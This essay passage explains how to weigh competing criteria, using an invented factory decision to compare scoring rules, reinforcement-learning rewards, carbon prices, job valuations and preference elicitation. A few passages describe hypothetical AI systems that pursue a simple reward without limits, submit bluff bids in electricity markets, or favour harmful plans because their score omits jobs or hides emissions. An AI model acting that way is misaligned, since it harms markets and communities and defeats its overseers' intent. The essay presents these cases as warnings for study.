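| Retrofit | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Compromise | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.28 |

The rule picks Compromise because its largest shortfall is 0.59, compared with 0.63 for Keep and 0.67 for Automate, even though its total is worse than theirs. But the rule counts only each option's largest shortfall. Compromise could lose another 140 jobs, with no saving in return, and its score would still be 0.59.

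One remedy is to sort each option's shortfalls from largest to smallest and give the larger ones more weight. Fairness researchers use a formula of this kind, the generalised Gini function, to combine the interests of different people. Someone also has to choose these weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Compromise still wins, with a weighted shortfall of 0.49 against 0.55 for Automate, and the loss of 140 jobs would now count against it.

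### When removing a loser changes the winner

Scaling every criterion from 0 to 1 still puts an implicit price on jobs and carbon. If the board treated the three criteria as equally important and added up each option's shortfalls, Retrofit would rank first with the lowest total, 1.10, followed by Automate with 1.17 and then Relocate.

Now suppose the site for Relocate becomes unavailable, and the firm removes that option from the list. The costs, emissions and jobs of the other four options stay the same, but Automate now ranks first with 1.00, and Retrofit drops to second with 1.17.

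Decision researchers call this rank reversal. In 1983 they reported a version of it in the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method for comparing options, where adding a copy of a losing option could change which option came first. At the factory it happens because Relocate set one end of all three scales, as the option with the lowest cost, the highest emissions and the fewest jobs. Without Relocate, the range of costs shrinks from €32 million to €16 million, the range of emissions from 50,000 tonnes to 30,000, and the range of jobs from 750 to 500. Automate becomes the cheapest option left, so its shortfall on cost falls from 0.50 to 0, while its shortfall on jobs rises by less, from 0.67 to 1.

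Giving these scales equal weight implicitly sets a price on jobs and carbon. With Relocate on the list, a difference of €32 million counts the same as 50,000 tonnes or 750 jobs, which implies €640 a tonne and about €42,700 a job. Without Relocate, the implied prices are about €533 a tonne and €32,000 a job. The board chose neither pair of prices. Because it declined to price a job, the implied price depended on which options were on the list.

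If the board fixes *p* and *j* in euros beforehand, deleting a losing option can't change the winner, because each option's score depends only on its own figures. The same is true if the board fixes the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0 and 800 jobs.

This matters more when a program generates the options. A search through a million plans will usually turn up some extreme ones that nobody would adopt, and if the software rescales automatically, those plans set the scales for all the others. Someone could also add a hopeless option to the list to get the result they want.

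### Thresholds, strict priorities and diminishing returns

Under a weighted sum, the 50th job counts for as much as the 800th. Several other rules drop that assumption, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines some of the main ones. Applying them to the invented factory shows what each assumes about jobs and carbon.

A board could set a minimum for one criterion and then optimise another. If it requires at least 500 local jobs and seeks the lowest cost, Compromise wins at €99 million. This rule selects an option that no weighted sum can. But under this rule, no saving makes up for falling below 500 jobs, and jobs beyond the 500th count for nothing. It therefore rejects Keep, which has 260 more jobs than Compromise and costs only €1 million more. If the board raises the minimum to 550, Compromise drops out and Keep wins.

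Another version counts how many thresholds an option meets. With limits of €100 million and 40,000 tonnes and a minimum of 500 jobs, Compromise is the only option that meets all three. Under this rule, 499 jobs counts the same as 50. Thresholds make sense when something changes at the limit, as with an emissions permit or a subsidy that requires a certain number of jobs, but they are harder to defend when someone chose 500 because it is a round number.

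Under a strict priority ordering, the most important criterion decides, and the next one matters only in a tie. If jobs come first, Keep and Retrofit tie at 800. Retrofit then wins if carbon comes second, and Keep wins if cost does. Automate wins if carbon comes first, and Relocate wins if cost comes first.

Giving jobs strict priority assumes that a single job is worth more than any amount of carbon. If Keep had 801 jobs, it would beat Retrofit despite emitting an extra 25,000 tonnes a year. Hardly anyone believes this, or that avoiding a single tonne of carbon is worth more than any number of jobs. Strict priorities are more plausible for requirements such as obeying safety law, which is the kind of case Bao and colleagues recommend them for.

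Diminishing returns are a milder departure from the weighted sum. Each additional job still counts, but later jobs count for less. For example, the board might value each of the first 500 jobs at €40,000 a year and each further job at €5,000, because the town could absorb some losses but would suffer badly if most of the work disappeared. With carbon at €100 a tonne, Compromise ranks first at €82.5 million, followed by Keep at €83.5 million and Relocate at €85 million.

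A board that rejects a constant price per job can still reasonably use a constant price per tonne of carbon. One factory's emissions are tiny compared with the world's, so its 50,000th tonne does about as much damage as its first.

Diminishing returns seems to fit the factory best of all these rules. It also requires the most from the board, which has to decide how the value of a job changes as the number of jobs falls, instead of choosing one figure for every job.

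### The dispute over a single reward

Most of these rules can still give each of the six options a single number. For a one-time choice, the difficulty is deciding which formula to use. A system that learns by acting faces a further problem, because it receives its score a little at a time.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each step. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that maximises the total reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. One example is AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward alone it learned to balance influence across the board against territory,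 and attack against defence, abilities that nobody had satisfactorily formalised. The paper adds that a single reward can also represent a weighted combination of objectives.

AlphaZero shows that a program with one reward can balance competing considerations. But in Go, influence and territory are both means of winning, so the rules determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The factory's jobs and emissions don't contribute to a single final result that could determine how much more pollution to accept for each additional job.

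Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is not enough. They pointed out that a linear weighting misses some efficient options, and that no single number can represent a strict priority ordering. (With six fixed options, a very large weight on jobs would imitate such an ordering, but this fails when the criteria can vary continuously.) They also argued that a system trained on one combined reward can't easily adapt when people's priorities change, because it never learned what each part contributed. They described a single reward as the special case in which the number of rewards is one, whereas Silver and colleagues had described methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

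The two papers are partly about different claims. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis concerns where abilities come from, and they distinguish it from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. The older hypothesis matters more for the factory. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it is true. A person's preferences have to meet five conditions:

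- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person prefers one or regards them as equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of a third outcome is added to both.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- A condition on time: putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor, whatever the futures are.

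Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a single reward assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. A single reward therefore can't express a hard choice, where neither is true. They conclude that anyone who writes a reward should know what it rules out, not that researchers should abandon rewards.

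Thresholds can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, and the invented factory provides a more concrete one. Suppose the board wants the lowest average cost that still gives at least 500 jobs on average across the possible outcomes. Choosing only between Compromise and Automate, it picks Compromise, because Automate has only 300 jobs. Now suppose there is an even chance that a planning authority will forbid any changes, which would leave the firm with Keep, and the board must decide now what to do if changes are allowed. Planning to automate gives an average of 550 jobs at an average cost of €98 million. Planning for Compromise gives 670 jobs at €99.5 million. Both plans meet the minimum and the first is cheaper, so the board plans to automate. If the authority then permits the changes, the board would switch back to Compromise under the same rule,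 although it has learned nothing new about either option.

The board could avoid the reversal by requiring 500 jobs in every possible outcome instead of on average. But it would then have to reject any plan with a one-in-a-million chance of 499 jobs, however much money the plan saved, which violates continuity. So the five conditions matter to the board as well as to people who build learning systems. A board may have good reasons to break them, but it can then end up with plans it won't want to carry out.

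Skalse and Abate studied rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. They showed that a rule for ranking policies on several criteria can be turned into one such reward only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Thresholds, strict priorities and judging a policy by its worst criterion therefore can't be turned into such a reward, except in trivial cases such as when the same criterion is always the worst.

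A simple example illustrates their explanation for the last rule. A program can improve either jobs or carbon at each step, and people will judge it by whichever total is lower at the end. The right action depends on which total is currently lower, so the program has to keep track of what it has done so far. A reward based only on the present step doesn't contain that information.

Skalse and Abate also describe an exception. If people want one particular policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, they can write a reward that makes it the best. A board that had already settled on Compromise could reward it, but the board would then have made the decision before the program started. Training also rarely finds the best policy in a complicated setting, so the reward has to rank the second-best and third-best policies sensibly too.

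Vamplew and colleagues are right about what one reward can express. But that doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' claim about intelligence, since a system could become highly capable by maximising a reward that leaves out much of what people value.

### Learning with several rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the criteria separate. After each step the program receives a list of numbers, such as one each for cost, carbon and jobs, and adds up each one over time. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes two main ways to use the totals.

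If people know how they want to trade the criteria against each other, they write a utility function that turns the list of totals into one number. The program then learns the policy that scores best. If they don't know, or expect to change their minds, the program learns a set of policies that suit different trade-offs, and people choose one afterwards. A board that raised its carbon price from €200 to €400 a tonne could switch to another policy without training the program again.

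If a utility function isn't a weighted sum, the program has to apply it to the accumulated totals and not to each step's rewards, because the two can give different results. Suppose a firm has promised an average of 500 jobs over two years. It employs 800 people in the first year and 300 in the second, for an average of 550. A program that checked the promise each year would record a failure in the second year, but one that checked the two-year total would record that the firm had kept its promise.

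The 2024 review also describes a system by Harland and colleagues that learns a set of policies and monitors how a person reacts to its actions. If the person seems displeased, the system apologises, revises its estimate of what they want and switches to another policy. Learning a set of policies may be impractical for large language models. Rame and colleagues instead trained a separate copy of a model for each objective, then blended the copies' internal numbers in whatever proportions the user wanted.

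Recent research has concentrated on covering more trade-offs. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the preferred trade-off is hard to predict and may change. For example, a robot should move fast when it has plenty of energy and carefully when it has little. The method in *PA2D-MORL* (2026) looks for large gaps in the frontier found so far and trains nearby policies further to fill them. The "smooth Tchebycheff" in the title of *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) refers to a smoothed form of the largest-shortfall rule.

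Researchers still use weighted sums. *MOCHA* (2026) defines the goal of learning as maximising a weighted sum of the totals, and uses different weights to obtain different policies. According to *TREX* (2026), methods that learn only one policy also usually combine the rewards into a single number. A program that finds its policies only by varying the weights can miss options like Compromise. This matters less if the program may choose at random between policies and people care only about average results, because a mixture of Keep and Automate is then better than Compromise.

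*MOCHA* measures a frontier by its hypervolume, the size of the region between the frontier and a fixed reference point. A larger hypervolume means the policies perform better or cover more trade-offs. It doesn't show which policy to use, so people still have to choose one, as the dam planners had to choose from their long list of efficient plans.

Most of this research also handles only two to four objectives. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a system based on one psychological theory of basic human values would need ten. The invented factory would need six once the board added the three further criteria about jobs. One group has tuned a language model with 19 objectives, so more are possible. But methods that work well for three may not work for many more.

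There is little direct evidence so far that separate rewards make AI systems better at handling conflicts between values. Bao and colleagues gave four language models 91 invented requests that involved conflicting aims, missing information or disagreement between the people affected. Only 13.7% of the 364 replies both recognised the difficulty and dealt with it suitably. They attribute this partly to training on a single reward. But they present the test as a small demonstration, and they didn't compare the four models with others trained on several rewards, so the test can't show how much of the failure came from the single reward.

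### When the score omits or misstates a value

Leaving a criterion out of a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero. At €200 a tonne and €30,000 a job, Keep is the best option for the invented factory. If somebody forgets to include jobs, Relocate wins with the lowest total, €94 million, compared with €100 million for Automate and €110 million for Keep. The optimiser still works correctly, but it recommends eliminating 750 jobs because its score doesn't include job losses.

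A misstated value can be harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose the score counts only emissions from the firm's own sites, but a contractor would produce 60,000 of Relocate's 70,000 tonnes. Relocate would then appear to emit 10,000 tonnes, less than any other option. At €400 a tonne and €20,000 a job, it would have the best score, €83 million, against €98 million for Automate. Counting all its emissions would raise its score to €107 million, the worst of the five efficient options.

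The board can't correct this by giving the climate more weight. Doubling the carbon price to €800 a tonne increases Relocate's lead over Automate from €15 million to €19 million, even though Relocate actually emits the most.

Examining more options can make errors of this kind worse. Suppose every option is equally good, but each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of €2 million. On average, the best-looking of six options will appear about €2.5 million better than it is. The best-looking of a million will appear about €9.7 million better, because the search picks the plan whose error raises its score the most. The strongest argument for using an optimiser is that it can compare vast numbers of plans, but doing so also makes accurate scores more important.

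Systems that learn for themselves can discover options that nobody listed. Silver and colleagues imagined a program that receives one point for every round pebble it collects. It might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a company to gather them. They offered this as an example of how intelligence could grow out of a simple reward. Vamplew and colleagues found it alarming because nothing in the reward would limit what the program did to get more pebbles. They also describe programs that trade electricity for households, with rewards based on comfort and cost. Such a program might learn to submit bluff bids, which could save its household money but distort the market for everyone else.

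These examples are hypothetical, but the 2024 review cites two studies which found that current methods of writing rewards often lead to errors. People also work to badly designed targets, and a plant manager with a bonus for cutting unit costs has a reason to favour Relocate. But the manager knows that the town exists and can object that the target ignores it, which an optimiser with no figure for jobs can't do.

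Keeping the rewards separate would make some errors easier to find. If the program reports cost, emissions and jobs separately, a director can see that the recommended plan leaves 50 jobs, which a single score of €94 million would not show. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which people review what the system did and then change the trade-off, the estimates or the list of objectives. They also want a system to hand the decision back to people when it is unsure which trade-off they would want. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should shut down safely if it can't reach anyone responsible.

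This works only if the system detects that something important is at stake. In the parrot example, it had correctly identified an animal. A list of separate rewards can omit a criterion as easily as a single score can. If the invented firm measured only cost, emissions and jobs, a plan that caused more workplace accidents would look no worse under either design, and the board would learn about the accidents only after people were hurt.

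## Where the weights come from

To make the invented factory decision, the board needs two prices, *p* for a tonne of CO2 and *j* for a job. It can look up an official carbon price, although these differ widely between governments. It has to estimate the value of a job from studies of what happens to people who lose theirs, or by asking people what they think a job is worth.

### How economists price a tonne of carbon

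The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm that one more tonne of CO2 causes. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) explains how the US Environmental Protection Agency calculated it:

1. The agency projects the world's population, income and emissions as far ahead as 2300.
2. A climate model estimates how much warmer the world would become if someone emitted an extra quantity of CO2 in a given year.
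3. Damage functions turn the extra warming and the rise in sea level into a sum of money for each later year. They cover effects such as deaths from heat, smaller harvests and flooded coasts.
4. Discounting converts each year's damage into its value in the year of emission, and the program adds up the results.

The agency used three sets of damage functions and three discount rates. It ran each combination 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities and averaged the results.

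At the middle discount rate, the three sets of damage functions estimate the damage from a tonne emitted in 2030 at $219, $233 and $238. The parts differ much more than the totals. One set attributes $179 to health and $4 to agriculture, while another attributes $104 to health and $103 to agriculture. The third comes from a statistical summary of earlier studies, so its total can't be split this way.

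The discount rate makes a bigger difference to the total. The agency used a formula from the economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = *ρ* + *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra euro loses value as people get richer. The pure rate of time preference, *ρ*, reduces the weight of people's welfare simply because they live later. At a constant discount rate of 2.5%, €1,000 of damage a century from now counts as €85 today. At 2% it counts as €138, and at 1.5% as €226.

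Economists can try to forecast *g*, but *ρ* is partly a moral judgement. *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Ramsey's view that it is "ethically indefensible" to treat the welfare of present and future generations differently. In a survey that EPA cites, economists' most common answer for *ρ* was zero, although the average was 1.1% a year. EPA instead chose values that match observed interest rates. Those rates reflect how people trade money now for money later, which may differ from what they owe their descendants.

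Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, publishes a figure for each view. Its *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026) gives €1,000 a tonne for 2026 if *ρ* is zero and €350 if it is 1%. In *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, the agency recommends that anyone who uses one figure also test the other.

The two figures lead to opposite choices for the invented factory, because Retrofit is better than Keep only above €480 a tonne. At €1,000 a tonne, Retrofit is better by €13 million a year, and at €350, Keep is better by €3.25 million a year. A board could accept every forecast about the plant and the climate and would still have to decide how much weight to give future generations.

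### Why official figures differ

The British government instead bases its carbon value on the cost of the emission cuts needed to meet the country's legally binding targets, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025). It prefers this method partly because estimates of climate damage are very uncertain. The value rises from £273 a tonne in 2025 to £398 in 2050, because the cheapest cuts come first.

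The three governments' figures for a tonne emitted in 2025 are below. The American figures come from the Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

| Country | Value per tonne | What it measures | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2023 estimate) | $130, $210 or $360 | Damage | Discount rate of 2.5%, 2% or 1.5% |
| United Kingdom | £273, plus or minus 50% | Cost of meeting targets | Uncertainty, for example about future technology |
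| Germany | €345 or €990 | Damage | Weight given to future generations |

(In 2020 dollars, 2022 pounds and 2025 euros.)

The British figure is useful to a ministry that has to meet a target cheaply. But the ministry can't use it to judge whether the target is right, because Parliament's choice of target largely determines the figure. The EPA warns against treating such a figure as an estimate of damage.

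EPA's estimates of damage leave out most harm from extreme weather, ocean acidification and the loss of species, so the agency concludes that they are probably too low. Eos' *With the Ocean Included, the Social Cost of Carbon Doubles* reports that one model's estimate rose from $51 to $97 a tonne when researchers added damage to fisheries, corals, mangroves and ports.

A program instructed to use "the official carbon price" would also need to be told which government's price to use and how much weight to give future generations.

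### The American figure since 2025

In 2008 a US court sent back a fuel economy rule that had put no value on cutting carbon emissions, saying the value was "certainly not zero". From 2009 a group of federal agencies produced common estimates of that value. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Delivers Letter Signed by Hundreds of Scientists Supporting EPA’s Proposed Update* (2023), EPA's new method would raise the central value for 2020 from $51 to $190.

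In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group by executive order. That May Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*. Clark told agencies that the government no longer had a uniform estimate and that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Clark argued that the uncertainties, including future economic growth and the right discount rate, were so great that a dollar figure would mislead the public when set beside more certain costs.

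Many of the difficulties on Clark's list are real, and EPA's 2023 report discusses several of them at length. But leaving carbon out of the total still prices it at zero. In February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for motor vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that EPA expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. The agency modelled four scenarios, with results from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion. None included a dollar value for effects on climate or health.

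Dividing $920 billion by 8.3 billion tonnes gives a rough figure of $111 a tonne, because the calculation ignores when the emissions occur. If each tonne did more harm than that, even the most favourable scenario would show a net loss. The lowest of EPA's earlier figures for 2025 was $130, but those figures count damage worldwide. Clark wants agencies to consider only harm within the United States unless the law requires otherwise, which would give a much lower figure and could leave the repeal with a net benefit.

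States can still use their own figures. WVTF's *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (October 2026) reported that Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, puts the cost at $262 a tonne. Steve Haner of the Jefferson Forum called the figure made up and said he does not believe CO2 is raising the planet's temperature by more than about one degree. Tim Cywinski of the Sierra Club was open to debating the number but wanted the damage counted. Part of their disagreement is about how much CO2 warms the planet, and no method of choosing weights can settle that.

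### What a job is worth

Standard cost-benefit analysis often gives a job a value close to zero. It treats labour as a cost, because a person who works at the plant can't produce something else at the same time. What a worker gains from the job is only

wage − value of what the worker would otherwise do

With full employment, a worker who loses a job soon finds another about as good, so losing the job makes little difference. Full employment is a much less plausible assumption in a town where the plant is the main employer.

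Economists have tested the assumption by following people after layoffs. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms went on to earn about 25% less a year than they otherwise would have. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) added up American men's losses over 20 years, discounted at 5% a year. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%.

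If workers at the invented factory earn €40,000 a year, losses on that scale would be €56,000 or €112,000 per worker, equivalent to about €4,500 or €9,000 a year for 20 years. With carbon valued at €350 a tonne, Keep is better than Automate only if each of the 500 extra jobs is worth at least €29,000 a year, €8,000 for higher costs and €21,000 for carbon. Even when unemployment is high, lost earnings would account for less than a third of that.

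People who lose their jobs lose more than earnings. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. Work may also matter to people apart from the money. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Some received paid work, some received the same amount in cash, and a control group received neither. Work improved wellbeing considerably more than cash did, and 66% of those who had worked were willing to continue for a time without pay. People in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill their days, so the effect may be smaller in a factory town. But the experiment makes it hard to defend giving the non-wage benefits of work a value of zero.

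The board can get a lower limit for *j* and a list of what else to consider from these studies. It has to ask people how much the plant means to the town, and whether jobs that Relocate creates elsewhere should offset those it removes, because the studies don't establish either.

### Swing weighting

People can't usefully say whether jobs are more important than carbon until they know how many jobs and how much carbon are involved. Swing weighting therefore asks about specific changes. For the five efficient options at the invented factory, it works like this:

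1. The analyst describes an imaginary plan with the worst figure on every criterion: a cost of €112 million a year, 70,000 tonnes of CO2 and 50 jobs.
2. The directors choose the one criterion they would most like to move from its worst level to its best. Suppose they pick cost, which would fall to €80 million. The analyst gives that swing 100 points.
3. The directors score the other swings against it. Suppose they give 75 points to the rise from 50 to 800 jobs, and 50 points to the fall from 70,000 to 20,000 tonnes.
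4. The analyst divides each score by the total of 225, which gives weights of 0.44 for cost, 0.33 for jobs and 0.22 for carbon.

The answers also imply prices. If 100 points are worth €32 million, 750 jobs are worth €24 million, or €32,000 each, and 50,000 tonnes are worth €16 million, or €320 a tonne. Keep ranks first, €2.4 million ahead of Automate. The directors can then ask whether they would pay €32,000 a year to preserve one job, and change their points if they wouldn't.

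### Choice experiments

Economists often prefer to infer weights from what people do. *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking* gives the example of house prices, which show how much extra buyers pay to live near a park or breathe cleaner air. But residents can't buy local jobs in a market, so researchers have to create the choices themselves.

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between described options, such as one plant with more jobs and another with lower emissions. Researchers assume that each option has a value, *V*, which is a weighted sum of its criteria, and that people usually choose the option with the higher value but not always. The standard logit formula gives the probability of choosing Keep over Automate:

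P(Keep) = e^*V*(Keep) / (e^*V*(Keep) + e^*V*(Automate))

A computer finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose it finds −0.1 for each million euros of yearly cost, −0.02 for each thousand tonnes and 0.003 for each job. Keep then has a value of −8.6 and Automate −9.1, so the formula predicts that people will choose Keep about 62% of the time.

Willingness to pay is the amount of money a chooser would give up for one more unit of a good. To calculate it for a job, we divide the job coefficient by the cost coefficient and ignore the minus sign, which gives 0.003 / 0.1 = 0.03 million, or €30,000 a job. The same calculation gives €200 a tonne for carbon. If people chose more decisively, all the coefficients might double and the share choosing Keep would rise to 73%, but willingness to pay would stay the same. Researchers can use the same method on language models.

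This simple version assumes that a job or a tonne always has the same value. Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, tested a more flexible model. They asked more than 2,000 Germans to divide money repeatedly between income and planting forest trees, and changed the relative price each time. In their model, willingness to pay for nature is proportional to

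(income / amount of nature)^*η*

This *η* is separate from the one in the discounting formula. It measures how poorly income replaces nature for a given person. The median was about 2.5, so if nature became half as plentiful while income stayed the same, the typical person would pay 5.7 times as much for a little more of it. The middle half of people had values from about 1 to 12, and someone with a value of 1 would pay only twice as much.

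Half of the groups in the study made choices with real consequences, and half made hypothetical ones. The groups also differed in whether they chose for themselves or for the public. These differences had only mild effects on the results, which is encouraging for surveys, since they usually can't make people pay. However, Drupp and colleagues could estimate preferences only for the roughly 1,500 participants whose choices were orderly enough to fit the model. A survey of townspeople would probably also include many people whose answers don't fit any formula.

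### Errors in stated weights

People often say they would pay about the same for environmental protection however much it would protect. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were dying. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

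Defenders of such surveys reasonably reply that the questionnaire also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so all three numbers may have seemed small. Other surveys have found that people are willing to pay more for larger benefits. But the study shows how badly one question can go wrong. If townspeople would pay the same total to save 50 jobs as to save 500, the implied value of a job depends mostly on the number used in the survey.

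People also adjust their weights too little when the range of a criterion changes, as von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Suppose Relocate drops out at the invented factory after the directors have scored their swings, which narrows the ranges to €16 million, 500 jobs and 30,000 tonnes. To value a job and a tonne as before, the directors should raise jobs from 75 points to 100 and carbon from 50 to 60. If they repeat their old scores, the implied value of a job falls from €32,000 to €24,000 and that of a tonne from €320 to €267. Keep then ties with Automate instead of leading it.

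Some methods make it easy to set weights without considering the amounts at stake. *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking* illustrates the analytic hierarchy process with a decision-maker who ranks jobs as twice as important as farm income. The example includes no figures for either, so its weights would be the same for ten jobs as for ten thousand. Swing weighting at least includes the amounts in the question the decision-maker answers.

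People also weigh the same things differently depending on the question they are asked. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) describes two road safety programmes. One would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 casualties, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. When people chose between them, 67% preferred the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties.

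The more expensive programme costs about $614,000 for each additional casualty it prevents. Most people who chose between the two programmes were willing to pay that. Almost nobody was in the matching group, who were asked what cost would make the programmes equally attractive. Tversky and colleagues explained that choosing leads people to favour the option that is better on the more important criterion, here safety, whereas matching makes them think about how much money to trade for safety.

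A board could make the same reversal. It might choose Keep over Automate because jobs matter more than money, then name a saving that would make up for 500 lost jobs that is smaller than what Automate already saves. Choice experiments rely on choosing, while swing weighting is closer to matching, so the two methods may disagree even when the same directors answer both carefully. Neither answer is obviously correct. An analyst who uses only one method won't see the conflict, so it seems worth using both and showing the directors where their answers differ.

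### Learning weights from human comparisons

Developers of language models use a close relative of the choice experiment. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, *r*, to predict the choices. The usual formula is the logit again:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Developers train the reward model to assign as high a probability as possible to the choices people made. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

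The method's great advantage is that nobody has to list the criteria or write down the weights. This helps with something like a backflip, which most people can recognise when it is done well but very few could describe in a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of short video clips.

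People are less reliable judges of a trade-off between jobs and carbon, and the reward model learns whatever pattern their choices contain. If 67% of them choose the safer road programme, the formula scores that programme 0.7 higher than the cheaper one. If the developers instead trained on the preferences implied by matching, where 96% favour the cheaper programme, the cheaper one would score 3.2 higher. Both models would fit their data correctly but recommend opposite programmes. Collecting a million more comparisons of the same kind would make the scores more precise without changing which programme each model recommends.

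Insensitivity to quantity carries over in the same way. If people approve equally of advice that saves 50 jobs and advice that saves 500, their ratings don't train the reward model to score them differently. The error may also be harder to notice than in a choice experiment, because a reward model has no separate coefficient for jobs that a director could look up and question.

People disagree with each other, too. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the people who compared answers for the study agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A single reward model has to turn those disagreements into one set of scores, which raises the question of how to combine different people's weights.

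### Money or points

Monetary valuation converts every criterion into money. Multi-criteria analysis lets a group of people set the weights, by swing weighting or a similar method, and can leave each criterion in its own units. *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking* compares both to a blender that turns apples and oranges into a smoothie, because both put the options on one scale.

The case for valuing effects in money is that it includes, in principle, everyone affected and makes decisions in different places comparable. If two ministries use the same carbon value, neither will spend £500 to avoid a tonne that the other could have avoided for £100. Monetary values also make it harder to overlook large benefits that nobody sells. The EPA estimated that the 1990 Clean Air Act would bring benefits of $2 trillion by 2020 at a cost of $65 billion.

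But willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so the wish for clean air can count for more in a rich neighbourhood than in a poor one. Economists can correct for this by giving poorer people's money more weight, but someone has to choose those weights too.

Multi-criteria analysis avoids that problem and can include things that have no credible price, such as what a plant means to its town. The people who set the weights can discuss them, see which option wins and revise them. The weakness is that this group is usually small. Twelve people may represent a town reasonably well, but they can't represent everyone affected by carbon emissions.

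This suggests putting a price on carbon and deciding how much jobs should count through discussion. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever the factory stands, so the board has little reason to set its own price. The harm from a lost job depends on the town, so the people there are better placed to judge it.

Adding the price of carbon to the cost also shortens the list of options at the invented factory. At €350 a tonne, Automate beats Relocate on both combined cost and jobs, and Keep has a lower combined cost than Retrofit with the same number of jobs. That leaves Automate, Compromise and Keep, and the choice between Automate and Keep again depends on whether a job is worth €29,000 a year. At €1,000 a tonne, Retrofit replaces Keep on the list, and the 500 jobs would have to be worth €42,000 each.

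## How consistently people weigh several considerations

A director who has decided that a job is worth €32,000 a year still has to apply that figure the same way at every plant and meeting. Psychologists have studied this kind of skill for nearly a century. They usually ask experts to combine several facts into a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and compare the experts' predictions with those from a simple formula.

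### Judgement against formula

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess made one of the earliest comparisons of expert judgement with a simple count, using the records of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each person, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

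The gap was larger in a 1941 study. The researcher set the weights for a 30-item scale by judgement and used it to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the hospital's psychiatrists for about 45%, based on the percentages that Grove and Meehl reproduce. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, so the scale combined much the same kind of information that the psychiatrists used.

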